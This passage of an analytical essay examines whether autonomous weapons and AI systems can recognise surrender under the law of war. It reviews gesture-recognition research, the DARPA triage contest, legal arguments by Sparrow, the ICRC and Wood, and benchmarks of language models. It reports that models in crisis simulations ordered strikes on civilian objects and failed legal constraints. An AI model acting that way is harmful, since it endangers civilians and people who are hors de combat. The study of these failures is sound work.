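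In Winter's terms, detecting a person is observation, and reading his posture and movements is recognition. Relating these to his surroundings and inferring his status require judgement. Winter's three categories don't cover the final step, holding fire, because a machine can judge correctly and still fire.

Winter argues that machines recognise things well, citing research on breast cancer screening and on software that finds weeds among crops. Unlike a tumour or a weed, a man lying still on a battlefield may be trying to deceive the software. Experts can usually check the software's answer afterwards for tumours and weeds, but not for him.

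### Perception since 2015

In 2015 Sparrow expected recognising surrender to remain difficult for robots for "perhaps the next several decades". His reasons were that even the best computer vision could not reliably recognise objects in real time from a moving platform, in natural light and varied surroundings, and that the signs of surrender depend on context.

His account of computer vision is now out of date. By late 2026, widely available software can find people in live video and estimate the positions of their joints. Vision-language models, which process images and text together, can describe what someone in a picture is doing and answer questions about it. Such a model would probably describe a soldier as surrendering if it were given a clear photograph of him with his hands up and a rifle at his feet. Battlefield images are often much less clear, especially those from the cheap analogue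 cameras on many FPV drones.

Sparrow's point about context has held up better. A model can describe a man running from a truck without having any information about the leaflets that promised to spare anyone who abandoned his vehicle. Even detecting a weapon may not show whether someone has surrendered. Sparrow suggested that a robot might identify soldiers by looking for a person-sized heat source with a firearm close by, but a man who had just dropped his rifle at his feet would still fit that description.

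He wrote that if humans can recognise surrender, a sophisticated enough machine could in theory do it too.

### Raised arms

Samsung's SGR-A1, a sentry gun developed for South Korea's border with the North, reportedly treats raised arms as surrender. This would be a fairly easy setting for gesture recognition, since the gun is fixed and watches ground that nobody is supposed to cross. But the reported feature does not show how often the gun would miss the gesture, or what it would do if a man raised only one arm because the other was broken.

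There appears to be no public benchmark for recognising surrender. Two searches of arXiv, where computer scientists post much of their research, found no dataset or test for recognising it from images. The searches did not cover the wider web or PubMed, the medical database, and armies may have unpublished tests.

The closest public research is on teaching drones and robots to respond to hand signals. For *UAV-GESTURE* (2019), a hovering drone filmed ten people outdoors as they made 13 signals used to direct aircraft and helicopters. The dataset has 119 clips totalling about 25 minutes, and a baseline system identified the signals with 91.9% accuracy. But these people were deliberately performing signals from a known list. A frightened soldier may invent his own signal, as Anitin did, or make a movement that is not a signal.

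Higher scores can be misleading. In 2021 Chang Liu and Tamás Szirányi reported more than 99% accuracy for a system that recognises ten rescue gestures from a drone. Their software reduces each person in a video frame to a stick figure with 18 joints, and a neural network classifies the figure. Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation*, points out that all the data came from six people. Liu and Szirányi had randomly assigned 90% of the samples to training and 10% to testing, so the same people had to appear in both sets.

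The network could therefore score well by learning how those six people moved. Varga worked from the published charts and the description of the data, so his criticism does not establish how accurate the system would be with people it was not trained on. That is the accuracy that matters, because the training data will almost never include the soldier who is surrendering. The mistake is common. Varga cites a review by Kapoor and Narayanan that found at least 294 papers, across 17 disciplines, in which information had leaked between training and testing in some form.

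Even perfect gesture recognition would not establish what a gesture meant. *FR-GESTURE* (2026) is a set of 3,312 samples for training ground robots to help emergency crews, recorded at distances of one to seven metres. It includes 12 signals. Raised hands mean "I need help", and raised hands with the palms crossed above the head mean that the operation is finished. A robot trained on these samples could therefore classify a soldier's gesture of surrender as a request for help, and that classification would match its training labels.

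Stick figures make this harder to fix. They are popular in gesture recognition partly because they leave out the background, so a change of scenery is less likely to cause errors. But in a surrender, the background may include a rifle on the ground or an armed man standing behind the one with his hands up. A system that uses stick figures would need another way to take these into account.

### Wounded people seen from a drone

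*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way for weapons to recognise people who are injured or surrendering. Its authors, from the German armed forces' university in Hamburg and a military staff college, made the proposal after footage from Ukraine showed a drone dropping grenades on an apparently injured soldier. They call a person's visible condition a "passive protective emblem". A wound or a gesture of surrender would mark a person as protected, just as a red cross marks a hospital, and the attacking system would have to notice it.

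The paper proposes collecting drone footage from the internet and military archives, labelling the people in it, and training a model to classify them as protected or unprotected. If the model detected a protected person, the system would alert an operator or abort the attack. The paper contains no dataset, trained model or results, so it doesn't measure recognition or conduct.

The proposal also shows how difficult the labelling would be. Its example images, from YouTube, include wounded or dead people as well as soldiers hiding. Hinck and colleagues want the model to protect the wounded but not soldiers lying in ambush. Someone labelling the footage would often have to guess which was which from the same images the model is given. If the labels were wrong, the model could learn the mistakes and still score well on a test labelled the same way.

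Hinck and colleagues also define the protected condition more broadly than the law does. At one point they include every situation except active participation in combat, which would cover a soldier asleep in his barracks and a column in retreat. An army may lawfully attack both. A model trained on this definition could classify images as intended and still misjudge whether the people in them are legally protected.

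Emergency medicine provides more evidence about injuries. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the *Triage Challenge*, a three-year contest to help medics decide whom to treat first after an incident with many casualties. In the 2024 field event, described in DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*, teams put sensors on drones and ground robots to find casualties and assess them from a distance.

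The 2025 event was harder. According to Battelle, a research organisation that entered the contest, actors and manikins played the casualties. The organisers added obstacles, degraded the sensors' view and had some casualties walk around or change condition during the exercise. Teams gained points for each part of an injury they identified correctly and lost points for wrong reports.

In the results in DARPA's *Systems Competition*, the top team, DART, scored 728 points over two runs, with 536 in one and 192 in the other. Three other teams beat it in its weaker run. UAS-DTU, by contrast, improved from 109 points in the first run to 278 in the second. Only one self-funded team reached the minimum standard for a prize. The totals combine correct answers and penalties, so we can't tell from them how many injuries each team missed or reported wrongly. But the large swings between runs suggest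 that a system's score in one scenario is a poor predictor of its score in another.

The finals took place from 5 to 13 November 2026. DARPA's *Systems Competition* rules gave a quarter of the marks for locating casualties quickly and accurately, and a quarter for a fast, accurate first assessment of how urgently each needed treatment. The rest depended on evacuation decisions and on how many severely injured people the medics treated in time. RoboScout won the $1.5 million grand prize. DART came second overall and won the separate awards for finding casualties, rapid triage and trauma assessment. As in 2025, these results rank the teams but do not give an error rate for recognising injuries.

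The contest measured how well machines dealt with injuries, working with medics in the finals. It did not test gestures, legal status or decisions to hold fire. A triage system could also rank casualties correctly by urgency without establishing which of them can still fight. A soldier bleeding internally may need a surgeon at once and still be able to shoot, while one with two broken arms can wait longer for treatment but cannot use his rifle.

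The use of actors makes the results harder still to apply to war. Machines in the contest scored points for classifying actors with painted wounds as injured. That makes sense for training rescuers, but a machine that did the same on a battlefield could be fooled by feigned injury. A contest that rewarded machines for detecting fakers would need some uninjured actors to play dead, and would have to penalise teams whose machines mistook unconscious people for fakers.

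### Language models and the law of war

Other researchers have tested judgement more directly by giving language models written questions about war. Militaries are already adopting these models. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that AI companies largely set their own safety standards, and that their tests for whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover international law or military decision support.

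Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, tested whether eight models would refuse requests that break the law of war. They used 322 prompts, including requests for advice on targeting civilians or using prohibited weapons, according to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained its refusals most often, at a rate of 80%. The experiment tested how chatbots respond to plainly unlawful requests. If a user requests an attack on "the armed man by the wall" and the man has just surrendered, the request is unlawful, but its wording does not show this.

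*ARMOR 2025* (2026) put 519 prompts based on military doctrine to 21 commercial models and measured their accuracy and how often they refused to answer. The prompts followed the stages of a military decision-making framework: observe, orient, decide and act. It found "critical gaps in safety alignment". The prompts were written questions, so even those about observing did not require a model to watch anything.

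In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 play opposing countries in 90 simulated crises. All three models ordered attacks on civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The models also tolerated more harm to civilians as the crises went on. They were ordinary commercial models, now old, rather than systems adapted for military use, and Drinkall did not test surrender.

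Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed of these tests, *WARBENCH*. They wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and asked nine models to draft a plan for each. A model's compliance score is the share of legal constraints that its plans met. In the standard test, scores ranged from 92.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31.0% for Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop.

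Models that identified more of the relevant legal constraints also complied with more of them, so Li and colleagues attribute most violations to models failing to notice the constraint. Asking models to reason explicitly before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points among the five that supported it. Refusing to answer was a poor sign of legal understanding. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1%, but Claude had the higher compliance score.

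The scores are uncertain by several points. Military law experts wrote checklists for judging the plans, but three language models applied them and decided by majority vote. All three were among the nine models under test, so each helped judge its own plans. In a check on 27 scenarios, two of the judges agreed with human experts 92.6% of the time and the third 85.2%. Each judge's error rate was therefore about as large as the best model's violation rate, or larger. Voting may have cancelled some of these errors, but small differences between the leading models mean little. The gap between 92% and 31% is too large to be explained by judging errors.

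*WARBENCH* has no separate category for surrender or incapacitation. The violations it recorded were mainly disproportionate force (38%), attacks on protected sites (27%), indiscriminate attacks on civilians (19%) and restricted weapons (11%). The scenarios also give the model much of the information it would otherwise have to observe and recognise. In one, rebels hold a building beside a maternity hospital during a dust storm. The model reads in the prompt that dust has covered the red crosses on the hospital roof and that more than 800 wounded civilians and other non-combatants are inside, whereas a camera on a drone above the real building might show only a dusty roof.

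DeepSeek-V3.2's plan for this scenario cited the law but still endangered people the law protects. It forbade tanks to fire at the building, because it might collapse onto the hospital. But it also told snipers to shoot the fuel cans on rebel vehicles, which Li and colleagues place in the courtyard shared with the hospital, where an explosion could have killed many patients. They also criticised the plan for making soldiers identify a hostile act before firing at armed fighters, arguing that the delay would lead to deaths on the soldiers' own side. The law permits such caution, and a scoring system that penalises it could push developers towards models that mistakenly spare fewer people but wrongly attack more.

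The models did worse when information was missing or contradictory. Claude Opus 4.6's score for tactical decisions fell from 0.84 to 0.52 out of 1 when the researchers removed 60% of the sentences from the scenarios, and to 0.48 when they replaced 40% of the tactical details with conflicting reports. These scores measure tactical quality rather than compliance with the law, but the models failed in ways that would also matter for surrender. They often relied on a simple number such as troop strength, or followed one report and ignored the other, instead of becoming more cautious or asking for more information.

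Speed was another obstacle. On a laptop, the three smallest models took an average of 17 to 31 seconds to produce a decision, depending on how far the researchers had compressed them. A fighter's legal status can change several times in that period. Compression made the models faster but less compliant with the law. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5% in its most compressed form. These tests date from January and February 2026, and stronger models have appeared since, so the figures don't set an upper limit for small models. The models that complied best ran on remote servers, so a weapon that depended on one would need a working data link. If that link were fast enough for video, a human operator could also check whether someone was surrendering.

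## Must the weapon itself recognise surrender, and how reliably?

An army may be able to use a weapon that cannot recognise surrender, provided that a person can check for surrender first or that nobody is likely to surrender to the weapon. Armies already use artillery this way. A shell in flight will kill a man who raises his hands a second before it lands, and Article 41 does not require gunners to use shells that can detect his surrender.

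The law of war places its duties on people rather than on weapons. The ICRC reasons in its position paper that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so they can obey the law only through human decisions, and that a human always makes the decision to launch an attack. Nathan Wood, a philosopher who defends autonomous weapons in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, agrees. In his view, a weapon only executes processes for the person who deployed it, and does not itself choose or act. The duty to a soldier who surrenders therefore falls on the weapon's user, and the dispute is about how the user can meet it after deploying the weapon.

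### The torpedo and the underwater hunter

For Sparrow, the answer depends largely on how tight a leash the weapon is on. A weapon on a tight leash has only a few possible targets, which the person launching it can already observe, and it strikes soon after launch, so that person can look for signs of surrender before firing. Sparrow's example is a homing torpedo. An American Mk 48 may travel for as long as forty minutes towards a ship at maximum range, and if the crew surrender in that time, the torpedo will hit them anyway. Sparrow calls this a tragedy but not a war crime, as long as the ship was a lawful target at launch and had given no sign of surrendering.

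Forty minutes is a long time for a weapon under close human control. The control is close mainly because someone chose this ship and considered whether its crew had surrendered.

When a weapon roams widely without close supervision, nobody checks whether its targets have surrendered. Sparrow imagines an unmanned submarine ordered to attack all military shipping in a wide area. Whoever launches it has little idea which ships it will meet or what their crews will be doing. The longer it roams, the more likely it is to meet a crew that has surrendered, although the risk does not grow in proportion to time, because opposing forces eventually take surrendered crews into custody.

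The same rule could cover both weapons. Whoever launches the weapon would be responsible for the result, and could launch it only if the chance of a wrongful attack was low enough. That chance depends on how often the weapon encounters people who have surrendered and how often it fails to recognise the surrender. The figures below are invented.

| | Blind torpedo | Roaming hunter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the target has surrendered before the strike | 0.1% | 5% |
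| Share of surrenders the weapon misses | 100% | 20% |
| Launches that end in a wrongful attack | 0.1% | 1% |

The torpedo cannot recognise surrender, yet it makes a tenth as many wrongful attacks as the hunter. To match the torpedo, the hunter would have to miss no more than 2% of surrenders (0.001 / 0.05). The table assumes one target per launch. If the hunter met ten ships on a patrol, with a 1% risk of wrongful attack each time, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10%.

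A crew who have surrendered, however, are better off facing the hunter, which will spare them four times out of five, than the torpedo, which will certainly hit them. A user who wants as few wrongful attacks as possible should prefer the torpedo, but one who thinks every person must have a real chance to surrender may not.

Sparrow raises a related objection to judging a launch only by its overall risk. Attackers must take reasonable precautions, and they may owe this duty to the particular person whose life is at stake. If so, working out before launch that few people will die wrongly is not enough, because no human has considered whether this crew had surrendered, whereas the officer who fires the torpedo has.

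The hunter's commander may also have broken the ban on denying quarter, even though he has not ordered that there be no survivors and may wish the weapon were better at recognising surrender. According to Sparrow, whether the commander has done wrong depends on whether the ban requires commanders to safeguard the opportunity to surrender or only forbids them to deny it intentionally.

Mines are the closest precedent, and the law bans only some of them. A 1907 treaty bans drifting contact mines that stay dangerous for more than an hour, and the 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines. Anti-tank mines and tethered naval mines remain lawful, although they cannot recognise surrender either. Sparrow leaves open whether it is ethical to launch a weapon that may strike months later. He accepts that it might be if the risk is low enough, but he still has the intuition that it is wrong to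 release something that may strike whether or not its target has surrendered.

### Judging every strike in advance

The ICRC takes a firmer position, at least on weapons that target people. It counts each strike by an autonomous weapon as an attack that begins when the user activates the weapon. The user must therefore judge, before activating it, whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it is active. That judgement must allow for every relevant change the user could reasonably foresee.

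Nobody can do this unless very little is likely to change. The ICRC would therefore limit autonomous weapons to targets whose legal classification will probably stay the same until the strike, such as radars and warships. People do not meet that condition, because their status depends on countless kinds of movement and behaviour. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. This is one of its reasons for proposing a ban on that use.

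The contrast between objects and people is less sharp than this suggests, because a warship may look the same to a sensor after its crew have surrendered. The problem of surrender therefore arises even for Sparrow's underwater hunter, which attacks only ships.

The ICRC adds that attacking people with weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury may amount to denial of quarter, especially at scale. Suppose that 5% of the people in an area have surrendered, and that one such weapon attacks a person there at random. It will probably hit someone who is still fighting, and if it does not, its user can call the result bad luck. A commander who releases 500 of these weapons can calculate beforehand that he should expect about 25 attacks on people who have surrendered.

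Even so, 25 wrongful attacks in 500 are not the same as a policy of leaving no survivors. The ICRC says only that such use "may" breach the ban, depending on the circumstances. Its argument is strongest when the weapons keep attacking until nobody is left, because then surrendering saves no one.

### Wood's defence

Wood argues that critics judge autonomous weapons by a standard that the law applies to attacks. A bomb cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, so the people who drop it must choose where and when to do so. He thinks the same is true of an autonomous weapon with poor sensors, which can be used for some missions but not others.

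Wood relies on the requirement that surrender be clearly signalled. He adds that the recognised gestures, such as laying down a rifle, usually leave the person unable to do harm. He maintains that machines can reliably recognise such patterns and that some weapons already do.

Wood's argument about incapacitation depends on what an attacker can know. Under the Rendulic rule, from a trial of German generals after the Second World War, a court judges a commander on the information reasonably available to him when he acted. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and look at a man before firing. The pilot of a jet that strafes the trench repeatedly has almost no way of telling whether the first pass left anyone wounded, and Wood argues that the law does not require him to. The legal duties of an autonomous weapon's user would likewise depend on the weapon's sensors and its distance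 from the fighting.

Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside. He assumes the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill all the soldiers, whom it recognises by their combat dress. It would probably also kill three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Since attackers must minimise harm to civilians, Wood concludes they would normally have to use the drone.

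The example works less well for soldiers who want to surrender. A bomb gives them no time to do so, but a drone that moves from room to room may give them enough. If the drone fires at anyone in combat dress, it will shoot a soldier who has dropped his rifle and raised his hands.

Wood concedes much of this in a note, writing that a weapon that guaranteed the death of every enemy combatant would be unlawful because using it would amount to denial of quarter. Autonomous weapons therefore arguably need at least a minimal ability to recognise that someone is hors de combat. Otherwise their users must deploy them so that they do not need it, for example in a single strike after which the weapon cannot attack the people it has wounded. The drone in the command centre, which he expects to kill every soldier inside, appears to meet neither condition.

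He also now takes a narrower view of who is hors de combat than he did with Umbrello in 2021. He argues that an enemy is truly defenceless only when incapacitated or in detention, because even an unarmed man can kill and no amount of firepower can force him to stop fighting. On this view, the Iraqi platoon facing the tank brigade would remain a lawful target. The judgement would also be simpler for a machine, because a weapon would not have to compare its own armour with its opponents' rifles.

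### Where they disagree

Wood and the ICRC agree that people bear the duty and must make the legal judgement before activating the weapon, and that limits on time and area can make its use safer. They disagree, among other legal points, about the phrase "in the circumstances" in Article 41. Wood treats a weapon's poor sensors as part of the circumstances, much like the speed of the pilot's jet. The ICRC holds that choosing an autonomous weapon cannot in itself excuse a failure to take precautions that another weapon would have made possible.

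The ICRC makes that point about precautions for civilians, but the advice on deliberate blindness in the von Ruchteschell trial supports extending it to soldiers who surrender. A commander who has only a fast jet available may be unable to see a surrender, but one who leaves a piloted drone with a good camera unused and sends a weapon that cannot detect surrender has chosen not to see it.

Wood and the ICRC also disagree about who or what is the target of an attack. In Wood's view, the commander in his example is attacking the command centre, and a cleaner the drone shoots by mistake is an incidental casualty, like a cleaner killed by the bomb. If the same reasoning covers a soldier with his hands up, his death is a harm to weigh against the military gain. In the ICRC's view, everyone the weapon selects is the target of an attack that must be lawful, and no military gain can justify attacking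 someone who has surrendered.

Wood's reading is harder to accept for larger targets. If a commander can name a whole trench system as his objective, his weapons could shoot any number of surrendering men inside it, and each death would count as incidental.

The factual disagreement is about what machines can recognise. The ICRC holds that an autonomous weapon cannot reliably interpret context or ambiguous gestures, and cites a 2015 article by Sparrow. Wood is more optimistic and cites two articles about South Korean sentry guns, also from 2015, but he writes in a note only that the guns "are claimed" to recognise several signs of surrender.

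Better measurements could narrow this gap but would not settle what the law requires. If a weapon missed 2% of surrenders, Wood would ask whether the mission justified that risk. The ICRC would ask whether the user could be confident that each strike would be lawful, and a known rate of wrongful attacks would count against the user.

### Three standards of reliability

Sparrow considers three levels of performance we might demand of a machine. The lowest is to match actual soldiers in the field, including careless ones. This standard suits consequentialists, who judge the rules of war by how much suffering they prevent. A machine that equals the soldiers it replaces will attack no more surrendering people than they would have, and a better one will save lives.

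A stricter standard is to match soldiers who make every reasonable effort to find out whether the enemy has surrendered. It appeals to Kantians and others who hold that soldiers have duties to the individuals in front of them, however many lives are saved or lost overall. On this view, an army owes a surrendering soldier at least as much when it sends a robot as when it sends a person.

The third standard is near perfection. In its favour, Sparrow argues that we use reasonable effort to judge when to excuse a soldier, but the soldier's duty is never to attack someone who has surrendered. We excuse people partly because their senses and minds are limited, but there is no obvious upper limit on how well a machine could perform. He says "near" perfection because nobody can prove that a system will never fail. He finds this standard arguable and does not choose among the three.

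The choice of standard could decide whether an army may use a particular weapon. Suppose that in some setting ordinary soldiers recognise 80% of surrenders and careful soldiers recognise 95%. A machine that recognises 90% would meet the lowest standard but fail the other two. Article 41 is closest to the middle standard, because it protects people whom an attacker should have recognised as hors de combat, no matter how many of his comrades would have missed them.

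In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller argues that the relevant test is whether machines obey the law as well as human soldiers do, and that even most critics who object to the weapons' consequences accept this. But two of the critics he quotes, Amoroso and Tamburrini, ask for a weapon that does as well as "a competent and conscientious human soldier", which is the middle standard. Evidence that ordinary soldiers often make mistakes reduces what is required of a weapon only for someone who already accepts the lowest standard.

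A single percentage may also be the wrong way to express how reliably a weapon recognises surrender. Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, points out that a rifle that rarely jams in a laboratory may jam often in a sandy desert, and less often there if a trained marine keeps it clean. Reliability depends on the task, the setting and the user. The roaming hunter's 20% miss rate, for instance, might hold only in calm water with good visibility. Wood would therefore compare soldiers who use autonomous weapons with soldiers who use ordinary ones, rather than a machine with a person.

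*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* argues that supporters of a ban have not yet made their case, but it also suggests that many designs built with machine learning will fail reliability tests, and that for a time all of them might. It warns that arms manufacturers and interested militaries may then press for easier requirements.

### How well soldiers do

The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the best-known case that machines could outperform soldiers. Trabucco and Heller summarise his reasons in *Beyond the Ban*. A machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can hold fire while it gathers information, even if it is destroyed as a result. Its sensors will eventually observe a confused battlefield better than human eyes can. It does not feel fear, hatred or exhaustion, and an expectation of finding an enemy does not make it ignore new information. It can combine information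 from more sources than a soldier can, and do so faster. When it works alongside soldiers, it can also report any crimes they commit.

The first of these reasons matters most for surrender. A frightened soldier may shoot a man whose hands are moving, while a machine could wait to see whether he raises them or reaches for a weapon.

Trabucco and Heller complain that participants in the debate focus on the limits of machines and ignore those of soldiers. They want researchers to break each legal judgement into mental tasks, measure how well humans and machines perform each one, estimate how much either could improve, and identify the situations in which each does better.

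One example comes from Afghanistan, where American soldiers saw a group of women and girls cutting grass with sickles. Insurgents had attacked Americans in the area. The soldiers mistook the sickles for guns, and they mistook the farmers for men because the women had removed their headscarves to carry the grass. They opened fire, killing one woman and injuring four people aged six to seventeen.

Trabucco and Heller use psychological research to explain such errors. Stress narrows attention, lack of sleep slows reactions, and soldiers who expect to meet the enemy tend to see one. In one set of experiments, people holding a gun were more likely to think others were holding guns too. If the same effect occurs in combat, a soldier aiming his rifle may see a weapon in a raised hand. Training people to reason more carefully is of limited use in combat, where they often have no time to do so.

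The article also reports that human misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan. It adds that friendly fire in the 1991 Gulf War caused 24% of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles lost.

These figures show that soldiers make serious mistakes, but they do not give an error rate. We would also need to know how many vehicles crews identified correctly. A fairly small number of mistakes accounted for a large share of the losses because only eight of the 35 vehicles were lost in other ways.

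None of the figures concerns surrender. A human baseline would require knowing how many people surrendered within view of soldiers and how many of them the soldiers attacked anyway. It would also have to separate soldiers who failed to recognise a surrender from those who recognised it and fired, because better recognition would not have stopped someone like Sergeant Blackman. Without such figures, nobody can say whether a machine meets even Sparrow's lowest standard.

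The evidence about machines has the same weakness. Trabucco and Heller cite a security scanner that detects weapons on people walking through a doorway with nearly 95% accuracy. Heller cites software that sorts photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, about as well as people do. These results come from easy conditions, so it is misleading to compare them with the errors that exhausted soldiers make in terrible ones.

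### Is it only object recognition?

Trabucco and Heller argue that a machine doesn't need to understand context to recognise surrender. They say it only needs to know which actions clearly express an intention to surrender, such as raising a white flag or throwing up one's hands. The white flag example counts against their argument, because states disagree about what a white flag means.

Heller develops the argument in reply to Sparrow. He is right that surrender in law depends on what a combatant does rather than what he is thinking, as in *Korbely*. But he also describes the acceptable signs as a limited number of internationally recognised behaviours, which makes spotting them a matter of recognising objects. The ICRC commentary he quotes is less restrictive. It describes what a surrendering soldier does "in general" and then gives an alternative. The two Russians who threw a cardboard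 note out of their dugout used neither method, but the operators understood them.

Heller argues that fake surrenders are no reason to prefer soldiers to machines, because they fool soldiers too. Faking surrender exposes fighters to attack, so they would have stopped doing it long ago if people could usually see through it. Its continued use shows that it fools humans often enough to be worth trying, but machines might still be fooled more often.

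Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that Heller compares flawed humans with an imaginary, perfectly rational machine. They also object to measuring soldiers and machines on the same scale. They argue that the law of war developed around human beings and assumes that whoever decides to kill understands what a death means. This objection applies to all three of Sparrow's standards, because even a machine that recognised every surrender would lack that understanding.

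Their demand to judge weapons by how armies actually use them is useful even if one rejects the rest of their argument. They cite an American targeting system that let its operators approve as many as 80 targets in an hour. A human still approved each one, so it was not an autonomous weapon, but the pace shows that its users valued speed. Arkin's patient machine is technically possible, since a designer can make a weapon wait several seconds to see what a person's hands will do, but an army that buys autonomous weapons for their speed may set that delay to zero.

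## Can simpler signals or narrower missions avoid the problem?

An army could also try to avoid relying on its weapons to judge whether someone is surrendering. Sparrow examines four ways to do this. A human could approve each attack, designers could limit the weapon's targets or munitions, soldiers could carry devices that signal surrender electronically, or commanders could confine the weapon to settings where surrender is rare or easy to detect. He concludes that none of these removes the ethical problem without severely restricting what the weapon can do. But each leaves different people exposed, and some would be much easier to test than a general ability to recognise surrender.

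### Human permission before each attack

An operator who has to approve a strike can check for surrender first, as the drone pilots did with Ruslan Anitin. Sparrow points out that this works only if the weapon needs approval for every strike. If it needs approval only when its classification is uncertain, the operator will not be prompted to check a surrendering man whom it has confidently classified as still fighting.

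A weapon that needs a person's permission for every attack becomes useless when the enemy jams its radio link, or when a fight moves too fast for a person to decide. Working without a link and deciding faster than humans are two of the main military reasons for building autonomous weapons. A weapon that needs permission each time is not autonomous in the usual sense, so an army that imposes this requirement has in effect decided not to use autonomous weapons.

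Requiring an operator's permission to attack protects people only if the operator has the time and information to refuse. *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems* (Nardacci, 2026) cites research in which people respond to an expected signal in about 150 to 300 milliseconds. Judging whether someone is surrendering is harder, and under stress it may take seconds. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a surveillance drone's software has no category for possible surrender. It labels a man with raised hands "still present in threat zone", and the operator relies on that label and approves the attack. Operators who approve 80 targets an hour, as one American system allowed, have an average of 45 seconds for each.

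Testing whether a weapon ever fires without permission is much simpler than testing whether it recognises gestures. Engineers would still need to measure how often operators notice a surrender on their screens in the time they have, and nobody has published a human baseline for that.

### Attacking weapons instead of people

John Canning, an influential figure in the early American debate about autonomous weapons, wanted to restrict what they attack. As Sparrow describes the proposal, designers could program a weapon to attack only unmanned systems, only forces that are firing at the time, or only the enemy's weapons. They could also arm it with non-lethal munitions. Canning imagined machines that would destroy soldiers' rifles with diamond-tipped saws without harming the soldiers.

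If a weapon attacks only unmanned systems, nobody is there to surrender. But it may be hard to tell which systems are unmanned, since a robotic tank may look like a crewed one and some vehicles may operate either way. Sparrow also thought in 2015 that armies would have little reason to develop such a weapon. That objection is weaker now that Russia and Ukraine use drones in large numbers, because a weapon that could attack only drones would still be useful.

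A weapon that attacks only people who are firing would spare almost everyone who is hors de combat, since neither a surrendering soldier nor an unconscious one is shooting. It could still hit someone who stopped firing a second before the strike, or a man with his hands up beside a comrade who was still shooting. This restriction would be fairly easy to test, because the testers would know which rifles had fired and when. The main drawback is that the weapon would also spare lawful targets. Sparrow expects enemy troops to learn to stop firing whenever it is near, which they may lawfully do. The weapon could keep them from firing, but it could not attack them while they moved into position.

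Aiming at the enemy's weapons doesn't always protect people, because a strike on an artillery piece may kill its crew. Non-lethal munitions can also kill, for example when a rubber bullet hits someone in the temple or gas suffocates someone with asthma. Sparrow argues that people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked even with these munitions.

The law allows more attacks on equipment than Canning would, because it permits some incidental harm to a surrendered crew standing near an abandoned gun. This reasoning cannot extend to a rifle in someone's hands, and shooting at a rifle that a man has just dropped at his feet is not much safer for him. Canning's proposal therefore works best for large equipment that a crew can walk away from, and worst for infantry.

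### Surrender beacons

Sparrow also considers giving military units a beacon that would transmit an internationally agreed surrender signal on an agreed frequency. Engineers could measure how reliably a weapon received the signal at different distances and through jamming, without deciding what any gesture meant. Aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles could plausibly carry beacons, which would also help them surrender to human forces. He finds it harder to imagine every infantry unit carrying one, and thinks it wildly implausible that militias and insurgents would have the resources to equip their members.

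His main objection is that beacons would remove the need for judgement only if nothing else counted as surrender. If raised hands still protect a soldier who has no beacon, the weapon still has to recognise raised hands. If they do not, a soldier whose beacon is lost or broken cannot surrender to the weapon, even if he is standing in the open with his hands up and any human observer would understand him.

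Sparrow thinks people could reasonably disagree about whether such a rule would be acceptable. The rule looks close to a denial of quarter for anyone without a working beacon. On the other hand, no policy can guarantee that every attempt to surrender succeeds, so designers might have done enough if their weapons recognised beacons that states had agreed to carry. But Article 41 protects anyone who should be recognised as surrendering in the circumstances, whatever equipment he has. States would have to change that rule as well as issue the devices.

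Given this objection, beacons are not a complete solution, but they could still help. Suppose a weapon misses 20% of surrenders. If half the people who surrender have working beacons, and the weapon never misses a beacon, it will miss 10% of surrenders overall. People without working beacons would be no safer, and they could be in more danger if the weapon's designers or users began to treat a missing signal as evidence that someone was still fighting.

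Beacons also do little for people who cannot or dare not use them. An unconscious soldier cannot press a button. An army that forbids surrender may refuse to issue beacons, and a soldier whose own side shoots deserters may not want to broadcast his decision. Faking surrender would also be easy, because switching on a beacon commits a soldier to no more than raising his hands does, whereas Ukraine's instructions require him to follow a drone into custody.

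### HumanFlag's proposal

Nardacci, who founded the Human Flag Association (HumanFlag), proposes building surrender recognition into military AI systems instead of relying on human review alone. His working paper for the association lists several possible designs, including software that recognises gestures or spoken surrender, a rule against attacking while a possible surrender remains unresolved, and a way to pass ambiguous cases to a person. It does not endorse any one of them.

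Nardacci argues that this would be more than an optional ethical feature. If an army deliberately leaves out a technically achievable safeguard, he thinks lawyers should ask whether the army took feasible precautions and whether the commander who authorised the system did enough to prevent crimes. He does not claim that the law already requires any particular design, and his paper is an advocate's proposal, not a legal authority.

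Much depends on what is achievable, and his criteria for that include a prototype demonstrated in a relevant environment, a fast enough response, labelled training data, and independent tests against set benchmarks. Without a public benchmark for recognising surrender, an army could reply that nobody has shown the safeguard to be achievable. The proposal to pass ambiguous cases to a person is also hard to reconcile with his own point about speed. It would protect someone only if the weapon detected that the case was ambiguous and then held fire until the person answered.

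### Confinement to particular settings

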